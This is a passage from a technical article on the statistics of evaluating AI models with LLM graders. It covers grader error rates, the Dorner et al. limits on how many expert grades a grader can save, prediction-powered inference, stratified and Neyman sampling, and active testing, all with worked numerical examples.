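Fiedler tested reuse of the error rates on two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The answer key replaced the expert. The model graders saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and judged whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler used one third of the questions to measure the graders' error rates and the rest to test the estimates.

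In biology, the error rates differed widely between the models being graded. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's good answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The other grader, Gemma 4 31B, also failed about a quarter of Gemma's good answers and hardly any of Qwen's, which suggests the cause was how Gemma wrote its answers rather than a quirk of one grader.

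The table gives the estimated gap between the models, Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points with 95% intervals. Mistral Large was the grader.

| | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw model grades | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
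| Weighted PPI, separate corrections | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, reusing Qwen's error rates made the better model look 33 points worse, with an interval far from zero. Weighted PPI, using the same total number of labels divided between the two models, correctly favored the better model, but its interval also missed the true gap. All the biology estimates come from one random split of the questions, so this could be the result of an unlucky split.

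The maths result worries me less for its size than for how hard it would have been to foresee.

Mistral Large's J was 0.52 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Even with about 430 questions, an evaluator would have found no clear sign that the error rates had changed. Yet reusing the rates made a near tie look like a clear 9-point lead for Qwen.

Checking whether the grader's error rates hold for a new model also uses up most of the expert grades that reuse would save, because it requires expert grades of that model's answers. Weighted PPI would make better use of those grades. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval for the difference, and treating these as warning signs that cannot prove reuse is safe.

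Two small models and an answer key are limited evidence, and some corrections may carry over better. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI systems that talk with callers, reports a stable ratio between human and model scores for most of its metrics. It still recommends a separate correction for each metric and subject area, and human review for safety, where human and model scores differed most.

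### Why more model grades can't reveal the change

Model grades are nearly free, but they may not reveal a change in the grader's error rates. For example, a model would have a 72% pass rate if 70% of its answers were good and the grader passed 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. It would have the same pass rate if 60% of its answers were good and the grader passed 80% of good answers and 60% of bad ones. More model grades would make the estimate of the pass rate more precise, but they wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

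Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a similar result for graders that choose the better of two answers. Such graders often favour elaborate answers, and analysts try to correct for this by adding a term for elaboration to their statistical model. If the model also gives each answer its own unknown quality, the data cannot separate the grader's bias from real differences in quality. The model predicts the same choices if every elaborate answer is rated a little better and the bias a little weaker. In 48 sets of real comparisons, every possible size of the bias fitted equally well, and this remained true with 26 times as many comparisons. The "debiased" score therefore depends on what the analyst assumed, usually that elaborate answers are no better on average.

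Xu and colleagues propose two solutions. The first is to check whether the correction helps on a few answers of known quality. With at least 10 such answers, their test never wrongly approved the correction in 6,000 decisions, though they claim only that the error rate is at most 6%. The second is to show the grader a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. The two versions are equally good by design, so any preference must be bias. This method needs no expert grades, but it works only for features that an evaluator can change without changing the quality, so it would not show whether a grader overlooks subtle mistakes in a proof.

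### Assuming less

Several methods keep the error rates in the calculation without treating them as known constants.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) assume only that each error rate lies within a range. Within these ranges, they look for the combination of pass rate and error rates that best explains all the expert and model grades. The ranges come from the expert grades, contain each rate with 75% probability, and narrow as the number of expert grades grows. For the evaluator whose experts passed 75 answers, a would have to lie between about 87% and 95%, and b between about 27% and 48%.

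Using a range reduces variance but can add some bias, because the range may exclude the true rate. In the reported tests, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when the answers were also grouped by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few labels. The method makes estimates from a small sample of expert grades more accurate, but it still needs those grades for the model under evaluation.

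Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into the failure rate the model grader would report for a model exactly at the limit. Suppose the limit is 40%. The grader in the running example fails 70% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, so it would report 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 34%. The evaluator certifies the model only if the reported rate is below 34% by a margin wide enough to keep the chance of certifying a model at the limit to 5%.

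The margin has to cover the uncertainty in the error rates. With 100 typical expert grades, it is 6.8 points, so the reported failure rate must be below 27.2%. The model's reported rate is 28%, so it narrowly misses certification, although its true failure rate is 30%. If the evaluator knew the error rates exactly, the threshold would be 32.3% and the model would pass easily. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap. Experts alone would mark about 30 of their 100 answers as failures, which is below the 31.9% threshold for that test, so the simpler test does better here.

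A more accurate grader would reverse that result, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their test still has less power than versions based on PPI. With their test, however, the evaluator sees which kind of mistake the grader makes, which helps in choosing a better grader.

The safest way to reuse old expert grades is to use them only to improve the predictions, and to correct those predictions with new grades. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a predictor trained on earlier data and adjusts it with expert grades from the new setting. It uses cross-fitting so that no grade is used to correct a prediction it helped to fit. The original predictor and the adjustment have separate weights, like λ in PPI, and either weight can fall to zero. The estimate is unbiased for fixed weights, and in large samples its variance is no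 higher than that of weighted PPI or expert grades alone.

An evaluator could apply this by using the first model's 1,000 grades to learn, for instance, that the grader is too generous to long answers, and adjusting its grades accordingly. If the pattern holds for the next model, the adjusted grades predict the experts better and the interval narrows. If it doesn't, the evaluator loses some precision but does not get a biased answer. This requires a fresh random sample of expert grades for each new model.

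## How the model grader's errors limit the savings

The cost of an evaluation depends on how many expert grades each new model needs. In the running example, 100 expert grades combined with unlimited model grades would be only as informative as 160 expert grades alone. A much larger gain would require a more accurate model grader.

### The ceiling

The expert grades vary from answer to answer, and the model grades predict part of that variation. With enough model grades, the predictable part drops out of the error in the estimate. The rest is variation among answers that received the same model grade, such as the 180 bad answers mixed in with the 1,260 good ones that the grader passed. Only expert grades can average that out. Its share of the total is 1 − ρ², so

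highest savings factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²).

In the running example, ρ² is 0.375, so the savings factor can be at most 1.6. A factor of 2 requires a ρ² of 0.5, a factor of 4 requires 0.75, and a factor of 10 requires 0.9.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for pass-or-fail grades, no unbiased formula that uses only the grades can exceed this ceiling if experts grade a random sample. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be with a given amount of data. Weighted PPI with the best λ meets the bound exactly, which agrees with the proof and simulations by Chen and colleagues.

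Adding model grades eventually stops helping because they show only the grader's overall pass rate. The evaluator has to use the expert sample to estimate how far that rate is from the one experts would give.

This is true even when the grader has no bias. The evaluator doesn't know that the bias is zero and has to estimate it from the same 100 expert grades. In the worst case, estimating the bias is as hard as estimating the pass rate directly, so the model grades save no expert grading.

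When the evaluator compares two models on the same questions, the savings also depend on whether the grader's errors on one model are correlated with its errors on the other. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows this for successive versions of an AI agent. The errors might be correlated if, for example, the software patches for some tasks are hard to judge whichever model wrote them.

### Why a grader no better than the model saves at most half

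Evaluators most want help with the newest models, which may be better at the task than the grader is at judging it. Dorner and colleagues define this frontier case by comparing the grader's rate of agreement with the experts to the share of answers the experts would pass. If the agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the pass rate, ρ² is at most one half. The savings factor is then at most 2, so the evaluator still needs at least half the expert grades it would need without the grader.

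The savings are limited because the grader makes at least as many mistakes as there are failures to find. If a model fails on 200 of 2,000 answers and the grader is wrong on 200, then at best the grader fails all 200 bad answers and another 200 good ones. The variance of the expert grades is 0 among the 1,600 answers the grader passes, which are all good, and 0.25 among the 400 it fails, half of which are bad. The average of these variances, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.05. The variance over all the answers is 0.09, so the savings factor is 0.09/0.05 = 1.8.

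In the worst case, the grader passes every answer. It is still wrong on only 200, but those are all the failures, so its grades are useless for telling which answers fail.

When a grader makes as many mistakes as the model has failures, the savings factor is at most twice the model's pass rate. This limit approaches 2 only if the model is nearly perfect. For a model that passes on 70% of answers, a grader that agrees with the experts on 70% of them could achieve a savings factor of at most 1.4.

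The argument also works with passes and fails swapped, which matters for very hard tasks. If experts would pass only 10% of a model's answers, a grader that fails everything agrees with them 90% of the time but is useless. A grader that agrees with them 88% of the time makes more mistakes than there are good answers, so it too can save at most half the expert grades.

The savings can be much smaller when the grader and the evaluated model make the same mistakes. Suppose the grader judges answers to yes-or-no questions by answering the questions itself and gets 80% right, while the evaluated model gets all of those right and some others. Whenever the evaluated model is wrong, the grader is wrong too, and because there are only two possible answers, they give the same one. The grader therefore passes every wrong answer, and the only answers it fails are correct ones to questions it got wrong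 itself.

A model that is right 85% of the time then scores 95% with this grader. One that is right 90% of the time scores 90%, and a perfect model scores 80%, so the grader ranks the three in reverse order. PPI would still correct the scores, but Dorner and colleagues show that in this situation the savings factor cannot exceed 1.125. The example is extreme but not far-fetched, because earlier work they cite on image classifiers and similar systems found that a better system is usually right wherever a worse one is.

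### High agreement guarantees little

Kim notes that people who replace human ratings with a model grader typically justify it by reporting how well the two agree. Agreement is easy to understand, but it is a poor guide to either bias or savings. The graders in this table all agree with the experts on 84% or 85% of answers.

| True pass rate | What the grader does | Agreement | Grader bias, points | ρ² | Highest savings factor |
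|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Passes 90% of good answers, 30% of bad (running example) | 84% | +2 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| 70% | Passes all good answers, 53% of bad | 84% | +16 | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| 70% | Passes 77% of good answers, no bad ones | 84% | −16 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 90% | Passes 87% of good answers, 33% of bad | 85% | −8 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 91% | Passes a random 91% without looking | 84% | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

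The first three graders judge the same model and are each wrong on 16% of its answers, but their bias depends on how far wrongly passed answers and wrongly failed ones cancel out. If all the errors go one way, the grader gives a pass rate of 86% or 54% for a model whose true pass rate is 70%. Agreement of r allows a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction, provided there are enough good or bad answers for the grader to get wrong. An evaluator who knew only that agreement was 84% for every model could rely on the raw ranking of two models only if they were more than 32 points apart. Dorner and colleagues point out that leading models often differ by a few points at most, so ranking them reliably would take agreement above 99%.

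A large bias does not necessarily reduce the savings. The grader that is 16 points too harsh saves more expert grades than the one that is 2 points too generous, because PPI removes the bias and the harsh grader's passes are completely reliable.

The fourth grader makes 100 expert grades worth about 120, even though its agreement is slightly higher than that of the grader in the running example (85% instead of 84%). The model it grades has only 200 bad answers among 2,000. The grader fails 134 of them but also fails 234 good ones, so most of its fails are wrong. The fifth grader saves nothing, despite having no bias and 84% agreement, because it assigns grades without looking at the answers.

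A grader can also become less useful while its error rates stay the same, simply because the models improve. The running example's grader has a ceiling of 1.6 for a model with a 70% pass rate, 1.3 at 90% and 1.2 at 95%. As good answers become more common, more of the grader's fails are false alarms. (The evaluator needs fewer expert grades for the same margin of error at those pass rates, which softens the loss.)

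Youden's J, the gap between the grader's pass rates on good and bad answers, is harder to inflate. A grader that passes everything has a J of 0. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing graders by the average of their accuracy on good answers and their accuracy on bad ones, which ranks graders exactly as J does. Dorner and colleagues prove that J also limits the squared correlation from both sides. If θ is the true pass rate and J is positive,

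4θ(1 − θ) × J² ≤ ρ² ≤ J.

This puts ρ² between 0.30 and 0.60 for the running example, and between 0.10 and 0.54 for the fourth grader in the table. The true values, 0.375 and 0.17, are both near the bottom of their ranges, and Dorner and colleagues found the same pattern in real data.

An evaluator can estimate ρ² itself from the answers experts have already graded. Gao and colleagues ranked 25 to 35 automatic graders of machine translation on each of their six datasets by the share of human grades each grader would save. These rankings differed substantially from those based on the usual measures, which compare a grader's ordering of translation systems with the human ordering. The rankings by savings were also more stable when only some of the data were available.

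### Better graders, probabilities and panels

In the running example, the grader is better at judging than the model is at answering, so the factor-2 limit does not apply. Dorner and colleagues give a looser limit. If the grader makes ε (epsilon) times as many mistakes as the model, with ε no greater than 1, the savings factor is at most 2/ε. The grader is wrong on 16% of answers and the model on 30%, so ε is 0.53 and the limit is 3.75. Their proof contains a tighter limit, 2θ/ε, which gives 2.6. Both are well above the 1.6 that this grader can achieve.

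The limit is more useful for showing which savings are impossible. To reduce the number of expert grades needed by a factor of 10, the grader must make at most one fifth as many mistakes as the model being evaluated. If that model fails on 10% of answers, the grader can be wrong on no more than 2%.

An evaluator can get more out of the same grader by asking for a probability instead of a verdict, because a verdict doesn't show which passes are doubtful. Of the 1,440 answers that the running example's grader passes, 87.5% are good. Suppose it gives 1,000 of them a high probability of being good and the other 440 a lower one, and that 97% of the first group and 66% of the second are good. Using these percentages as the grades, and 25% for the answers the grader fails, raises ρ² to 0.45 and the ceiling from 1.6 to 1.8.

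The factor-2 limit in the frontier case still holds with probabilities. Dorner and colleagues convert the grader's scores into accurate probabilities, as in the example, and then measure agreement as the average probability given to the experts' actual verdicts. If this agreement is no higher than the model's pass rate, PPI again saves at most half the expert grades. For probabilities, they proved the limit only for PPI, not for every unbiased method.

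Adding more model graders helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine graders carried about as much information as two independent ones, in tests that mostly asked whether one sentence follows from another. The panel's majority vote was no better than the best single grader. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. An evaluator who treated a unanimous verdict as nearly certain would be badly overconfident, though PPI would correct the resulting bias.

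### Measurements, old and new

Dorner and colleagues calculated the ceiling on savings for models from 2023 and 2024. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and replaced the answer key with the grader's own answers. When the grader gave verdicts, the savings factor was below 2, often far below, for every pair of grader and evaluated model except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The factor was below 2 even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama 3 70B.

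They also tried probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B. These always improved on its verdicts, but the factor stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 and the slightly weaker GPT-4. It rose just above 2 for Llama 3 70B.

MT-Bench is closer to the work that experts do. Experts choose the better of two chatbot responses to an open-ended request. With GPT-4 as the grader, the savings factor came close to 2 for some of the six models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the factor stayed below 2 even when the strongest model in the comparison graded the weakest.

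Newer graders are more capable than these. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 graders on MT-Bench, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the human choice 84.9% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.51. For two-way verdicts, kappa equals the correlation when the grader and the humans choose each side equally often. If that was roughly true here, ρ² was about 0.26 and the ceiling about 1.35. This ceiling is lower than GPT-4's best results from Dorner and colleagues, but they used the majority vote of several experts and dropped ties, which tends to raise the correlation.

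*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.18 between GPT-5.2's judgments and users' votes, although the two agreed 72% of the time. The data were 5,360 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which one of the two answers came from GPT-4-1106-Preview, a 2023 model. A correlation of 0.18 makes ρ² about 0.03 and the ceiling 1.03, so adding GPT-5.2's judgments would make 100 votes at most as informative as 103. As this ceiling implies, weighted PPI gave only a marginal improvement.

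GPT-5.2 is much stronger than the older model, but the comparison still meets the definition of the frontier case. The older model won 76% of its comparisons, so a grader that always chose it would have agreed with more votes than GPT-5.2 did. GPT-5.2 probably did worse because each vote records one user's taste, which no grader can predict very well. Grades from trained experts with clear criteria should be more predictable, so 1.03 probably understates the savings in a medical or mathematical evaluation. The result still shows that using a newer grader does not guarantee savings.

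### Ways past the limit

The ceiling applies to unbiased estimates. An evaluator who accepts some bias can save more expert grades, for instance by assuming that the grader's error rates lie within certain ranges, as Shen and colleagues do, or by reusing error rates from an earlier model. Reuse can remove the need for new expert grades, but it assumes that the old error rates still hold, and that assumption failed badly in Fiedler's tests.

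The evaluator can also use the text of the answers to improve the model grades. In the study of GPT-5.2, a simple classifier used the text to predict where the grader would agree with users, and the estimate used the grader's verdicts only in those cases. This method had a lower error than weighted PPI in every setting tested. The ceiling still applies to the filtered grades, but their ρ² is higher. Training the classifier also requires human grades, so the method suits evaluators who have a stock of old ones.

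Another way to do better is to choose which answers the experts grade instead of drawing them at random. However, *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains from doing this overlap heavily with those from PPI.

The factor-2 limit is most likely to be beaten on tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Dorner and colleagues say their frontier result does not cover such tasks, because a weak grader can then be more reliable than a strong model. As *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out, the common assumption that checking is easier rests on research that compares producing a solution with checking one against a given standard. That research applies to an evaluator who has a reference answer or a detailed marking scheme. Without one, the grader may need nearly as much medical knowledge to judge a treatment plan as to write it.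 *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a test on factual questions that found no advantage for checking, and another study in which models were better at producing answers than at judging them.

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are an intermediate case. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models came within about 10% of frontier models when accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs counted equally, though their judgements were less consistent. The gap in proving ability is much larger, which suggests that checking proofs is less demanding than writing them. But *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tried three cheaper models as proof graders and found them either too inaccurate or biased in favour of certain models. Frontier models were too expensive for a benchmark of that size, so the paper did not use model graders for correctness.

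The grader can be almost perfect when proofs are checked by computer. If people write the theorem in Lean beforehand and the AI model supplies only the proof, Lean checks it, and the evaluator needs no expert grades of the answers. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) notes that even mature proof checkers have had bugs that let invalid proofs through, but such errors are too rare to matter for a pass rate.

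OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are different, because only about 45% came with Lean code. Suppose that experts would accept all of those and 90% of the others, for an overall acceptance rate of 94.5%. The first assumption is generous, since some of the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. If experts referee a random sample and the evaluator uses the presence of Lean code as the model grade, ρ² is only 0.05, and the savings factor is at most 1.05. Under these assumptions, all the uncertainty is in the papers without Lean code, but about 45% of the reports from a random sample would be on papers with it. If the experts refereed only papers without Lean code, the same number of reports would give as precise an estimate as 1.9 times as many from a random sample without model grades.

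## Choosing which answers the experts grade

In the example of OpenAI's manuscripts, all the uncertainty was in one group. In most evaluations, every group contains some uncertainty, but some contain more than others, and the model grades roughly indicate which. The evaluator can use these grades to decide which answers to send to the experts.

### Sampling each group separately

The simplest method is stratified sampling. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups, called strata, and experts grade a random sample from each. The estimated overall pass rate is the average of the groups' sample pass rates, weighted by each group's share of all the answers.

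In the running example, the model grader's verdicts divide the answers into two strata. It passes 72% of the answers, of which 87.5% are good, and fails 28%, of which 25% are good. Under proportional allocation, experts grade 72 answers from the first stratum and 28 from the second. If they pass 64 of the 72 and 8 of the 28, the estimated share of good answers is 0.72 × 64/72 + 0.28 × 8/28, or 72%, plus or minus 7 points.

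Stratified sampling is exactly as precise as PPI with the best λ, and both reduce the standard error from 4.6 to 3.7 points. A simple random sample of 100 can easily contain 78 answers that the grader passes instead of 72, and PPI corrects for the surplus after the experts have finished. A stratified sample always contains 72, so it needs no such correction. If the grader gives only pass-or-fail verdicts and the experts have not started yet, an evaluator can stratify instead of using PPI and avoid estimating λ.

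Leaving out a small term for the limited size of the pool, the general formula is

variance of the estimate = sum over strata of W² × V / n,

where W is the stratum's share of all answers, V is the variance of the expert grades within it, and n is the number of answers that experts grade there.

Strata based on an inaccurate signal still give unbiased estimates, as long as the evaluator samples randomly within each stratum and weights the strata correctly. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped answers by the evaluated model's own stated confidence, which was often far too high, and their estimates were still unbiased. The evaluator should avoid giving every stratum the same number of grades when the strata differ greatly in size. In one of the paper's tests, equal allocation nearly doubled the typical error compared with proportional allocation.

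### Giving some groups more than their share

Proportional allocation ignores how much the answers in a stratum differ. If every answer in a stratum were good, grading a few would be as informative as grading fifty. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, gives each stratum a number of grades proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its expert grades. This minimizes the variance of the overall estimate for a given total number of grades.

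In the running example, the standard deviation of the expert grades is 0.33 among the answers the grader passes and 0.43 among those it fails, so experts would grade about 66 passed answers and 34 failed ones. This lowers the variance by only 1.6% compared with proportional allocation. The gain is rarely much larger with pass-or-fail grades, because their standard deviation changes slowly with the share of good answers. It is 0.50 when half the answers are good and still 0.33 when 87.5% are. It becomes small only when nearly all the answers in a group get the same grade, falling to 0.10 when 99% are good.

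A sharper grader can produce such a group. Suppose it splits a very large pool into a confident group with 80% of the answers, of which 99% are good, and a doubtful group with the other 20%, of which half are good. Neyman allocation then assigns 44 of 100 expert grades to the confident group and 56 to the doubtful one. The standard error is 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 for proportional allocation and 3.1 for a random sample without model grades. Choosing which answers to grade this way gives a savings factor of 3.0, while the same split could not raise it above 1.7 with a random sample.

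The evaluator doesn't know the standard deviations in advance, but could estimate them from a small pilot sample. In the running example, however, five pilot grades from the pass group would all be passes about half the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the evaluator would send the experts no more answers from that group, even though it contains 72% of the pool and 180 of its 600 failures. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which noise from a small pilot made Neyman allocation less efficient than balanced allocation.

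Keeping the pilot grades in the final estimate can also bias it, as Liu and colleagues warn in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. If the pilot from the pass group happens to contain only passes, the evaluator stops grading that group and its estimated pass rate stays at 100%. If the pilot contains too many failures, the evaluator collects more grades and the estimate moves back towards the true rate. The extra grading corrects only underestimates, so the estimate for this group is too high on average.

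*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa et al., 2026) instead revises the allocation after each grade. Its algorithm draws a plausible variance for each stratum given the grades so far, then takes the next grade from the stratum where it would reduce the overall variance most. A stratum where all five graded answers passed may still contain failures, so it keeps some chance of being sampled again.

### Correcting within each group

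When all the answers in a stratum have the same model grade, PPI has nothing left to correct. A grader that gives scores, such as probabilities, leaves some variation inside each stratum. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, divide the answers into ten equal groups by score and apply PPI within each one:

estimate = sum over strata of W × [ average of Y over graded answers + λ × (average of F over ungraded answers − average of F over graded answers) ].

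The evaluator calculates a separate λ for each stratum from that stratum's grades, using the earlier formula. The strata can also be kinds of question. If a grader predicts the experts well on factual questions but badly on open-ended ones, separate weights let the evaluator rely on it for the factual questions and nearly ignore it for the open-ended ones.

Fisch and colleagues prove that with proportional allocation and the same λ in every stratum, stratifying never increases the variance in large samples. It reduces the variance unless every stratum has the same average expert grade and the same average model grade. With the grader that is 10 points too generous on long answers and 6 points too harsh on short ones, plain PPI makes too large a correction if a random sample contains too many long answers. Sampling long and short answers separately removes this source of error, which accounts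 for about 4% of plain PPI's variance if the grader agrees with the experts on 84% of answers.

The number of grades in a stratum should be proportional to its size times the standard deviation of Y − λF, which is what is left after the correction. This standard deviation is unknown, so Fisch and colleagues use the grader's confidence to approximate it. If the grader gives an answer a 50% chance of being good, the implied variance is 0.25, and at 90% it is 0.09. Wrong probabilities make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. For grades with more than two values, the evaluator needs a probability for each value, because the average score does not determine the variance. In Liu and colleagues' example of comparing two answers, a certain tie and an even chance of a win or a loss both have an average score of one half, but the tie has no variance and the even chance has the most possible.

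Unequal allocation again helps only when the strata are very different. Kim considers two strata, one where model grades predict 80% of the variation in expert grades and one where they predict 10%. Sending experts a larger share of the second stratum's answers reduces the number of expert grades needed by at most 12.9%.

Using more strata can increase the error. When Liu and colleagues divided 100 grades among 40 strata, with ten score groups for each of four types of task, 30 of the strata received only two grades. Using five score groups per type gave a lower error. With ten groups per type, even the best possible linear correction removed only another 1% to 5% of the mean squared error.

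### Active testing, step by step

Active testing gives each answer its own chance of being selected for grading. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Active Testing* for systems such as image classifiers. The method estimates the average loss, where loss measures how bad an answer is. For pass-or-fail grades, a failure has a loss of 1 and a pass has a loss of 0, so the average loss is the failure rate.

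1. The evaluator builds a surrogate, a separate model that predicts how likely each answer is to fail.
2. Every ungraded answer gets a chance of selection proportional to its expected loss, which here is its predicted probability of failing.
3. The evaluator draws one answer at random with these chances, and an expert grades it.
4. The evaluator records the loss and a weight that depends on the chance the answer had.
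5. If it is affordable, the evaluator retrains the surrogate with the new grade, then returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.
6. The estimate is the average of the losses multiplied by their weights.

The evaluator seeks out failures because passes add nothing to the total loss. With a perfect surrogate, the evaluator would draw only failures, and the weight of each would equal the failure rate.

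Suppose the model grader serves as the surrogate in the running example. It predicts a 12.5% chance of failure for each answer it passes and 75% for each answer it fails, so an answer it fails is six times as likely to be drawn as one it passes. About 70 of the 100 expert grades go to answers the model grader fails, though these make up only 28% of all answers. The experts would fail about 56% of what they see, so a plain average of their grades would give a pass rate of 44% instead of 70%.

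The weights in step 4 remove this bias. Kossen and colleagues took them from Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, who call the result the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. If there are N answers and M grades, and the answer drawn at step m had a chance q of selection, then

weight = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × [ 1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1 ].

At step m there are N − m + 1 answers left. If all of them are equally likely to be drawn, the square bracket is zero and every weight is 1. An answer with a higher than average chance of being drawn gets a weight below 1. On the first draw in the example, the weight is 0.43 for an answer the grader fails and 2.33 for one it passes. The factor in front of the bracket compensates for the shrinking pool, so that early and late grades count equally on average. The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the surrogate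 is.

The estimate is unbiased, but in the running example its standard error is still about 4.6 points, the same as for random sampling. Sampling by failure probability leaves few grades for the pass group, so each failure found there counts more than twice. With pass-or-fail grades, accurate probabilities and a large pool, this method always has the same standard error as random sampling. (Kossen and colleagues mostly estimated a finer loss, which grows with the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer and so leaves more room to improve precision.) *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead samples by the square root of the expected squared loss. For pass-or-fail grades, this is the square root of the failure probability, and it lowers the standard error in the example to 4.0 points.

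An evaluated model is a poor surrogate for itself because its predictions always match its own answers, so its most confident mistakes are the least likely to be selected. Kossen and colleagues found that a group of separately trained models caught most of these mistakes. In one test, the best surrogate was a much simpler kind of model, apparently because it made different errors from the evaluated model.

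Retraining a language model after every grade would take too much computation, so Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, put a few graded examples into the surrogate's prompt and do not update the surrogate after that. The surrogate can be smaller than the evaluated model. It can also select questions before the evaluated model has answered any, by favouring those where its own predictions are uncertain. The evaluated model then has to answer only the selected questions. Active testing did badly in one of their cases, which they traced to wrong labels in the dataset. A grading mistake distorts the estimate more when the graded answer has a large weight.

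Another drawback of LURE is that its estimate keeps the weights from early steps, even if the surrogate was still poor then. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) drops the weights and averages the surrogate's predicted losses over the whole pool, choosing answers to grade that will improve those predictions. This can work better with few grades, but the surrogate's errors carry over directly into the estimate.

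### Sampling where the grader is likely to be wrong

In active testing, the evaluator looks for answers that are likely to fail. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, look for answers on which the model grade is likely to be wrong. If π is an answer's chance of going to an expert, the estimate is the average over all answers of

F + (Y − F) / π if an expert graded the answer, and F if not.

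This is the earlier doubly robust calculation, except that the chance of expert grading can now differ between answers. An error on an answer with a 1 in 50 chance counts 50 times, instead of the 20 times that applied when every answer had a 1 in 20 chance. The variance is lowest when π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. In the running example, the grader is wrong on 12.5% of the answers it passes and 25% of those it fails, so a failed answer should have 1.4 times the chance of a passed one. This splits the expert grades about 65 to 35 between passed and failed answers, which is close to Neyman allocation.

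For numerical grades, Zrnic and Candès train another model on past expert-graded answers to predict errors. For pass-or-fail grades, they use the grader's probability p that the answer is good, and score each answer as twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. An answer with p = 99% scores a fiftieth as much as one with p = 50%, but under the optimal rule its chance of being expert-graded should be about a seventh as large. They therefore average the chances based on the score with equal chances for all answers, weighting the two equally by default when they go through the answers one at a time. With the sharper grader from before, sampling by the score alone would give the large group only 7 of 100 expert grades. After mixing, the group gets 44, which happens to be the Neyman allocation.

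These methods take the number of answers and the number of expert grades as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the ratio from prices. If every answer has the same chance of going to an expert, the best chance is

√[ (price of a model grade / price of an expert grade) × E / (Var(Y) − E) ],

where E is the grader's average squared error, or 0.16 in the running example. With expert grades at $500 and model grades at 50 cents, this is √(0.001 × 0.16 / 0.05), or 5.7%, about one answer in 18. If the expert's price quadruples, the share halves.

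A grader with a large enough error is not worth paying for. The limit is slightly below the point where E equals the variance of the expert grades, and beyond it the evaluator should send every answer to an expert. The grader that passes 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones is over the limit, with an E of 0.26 against a variance of 0.21. (This rule assumes the full correction of plain PPI. With a smaller λ, that grader would still help a little.)

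The chance that an answer goes to an expert can also vary by answer, in proportion to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on it. Answers whose expected error is above a certain threshold always go to an expert. In the running example, at the same prices, experts would grade 5% of the answers the grader passes and 7% of those it fails.

### Joining selection and correction

In July 2026, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combined active testing with the PPI correction. Let L be 1 if the expert fails an answer, and let G be 1 if the model grader fails it. They replace each loss L with

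L − λ × (G − average of G over the pool),

and then apply the LURE weights. The subtracted term averages zero over the pool, so the target is still the failure rate. When λ is 0, the method is ordinary active testing.

In the running example, the best λ is 0.625. A failure in the pass group then counts as 1.175 and a pass as 0.175, while in the fail group a failure counts as 0.55 and a pass as −0.45. The average is 0.30 in both groups, so drawing too many answers from one group matters much less. The selection rule also changes, because the evaluator now wants answers whose corrected loss is likely to be far from zero.

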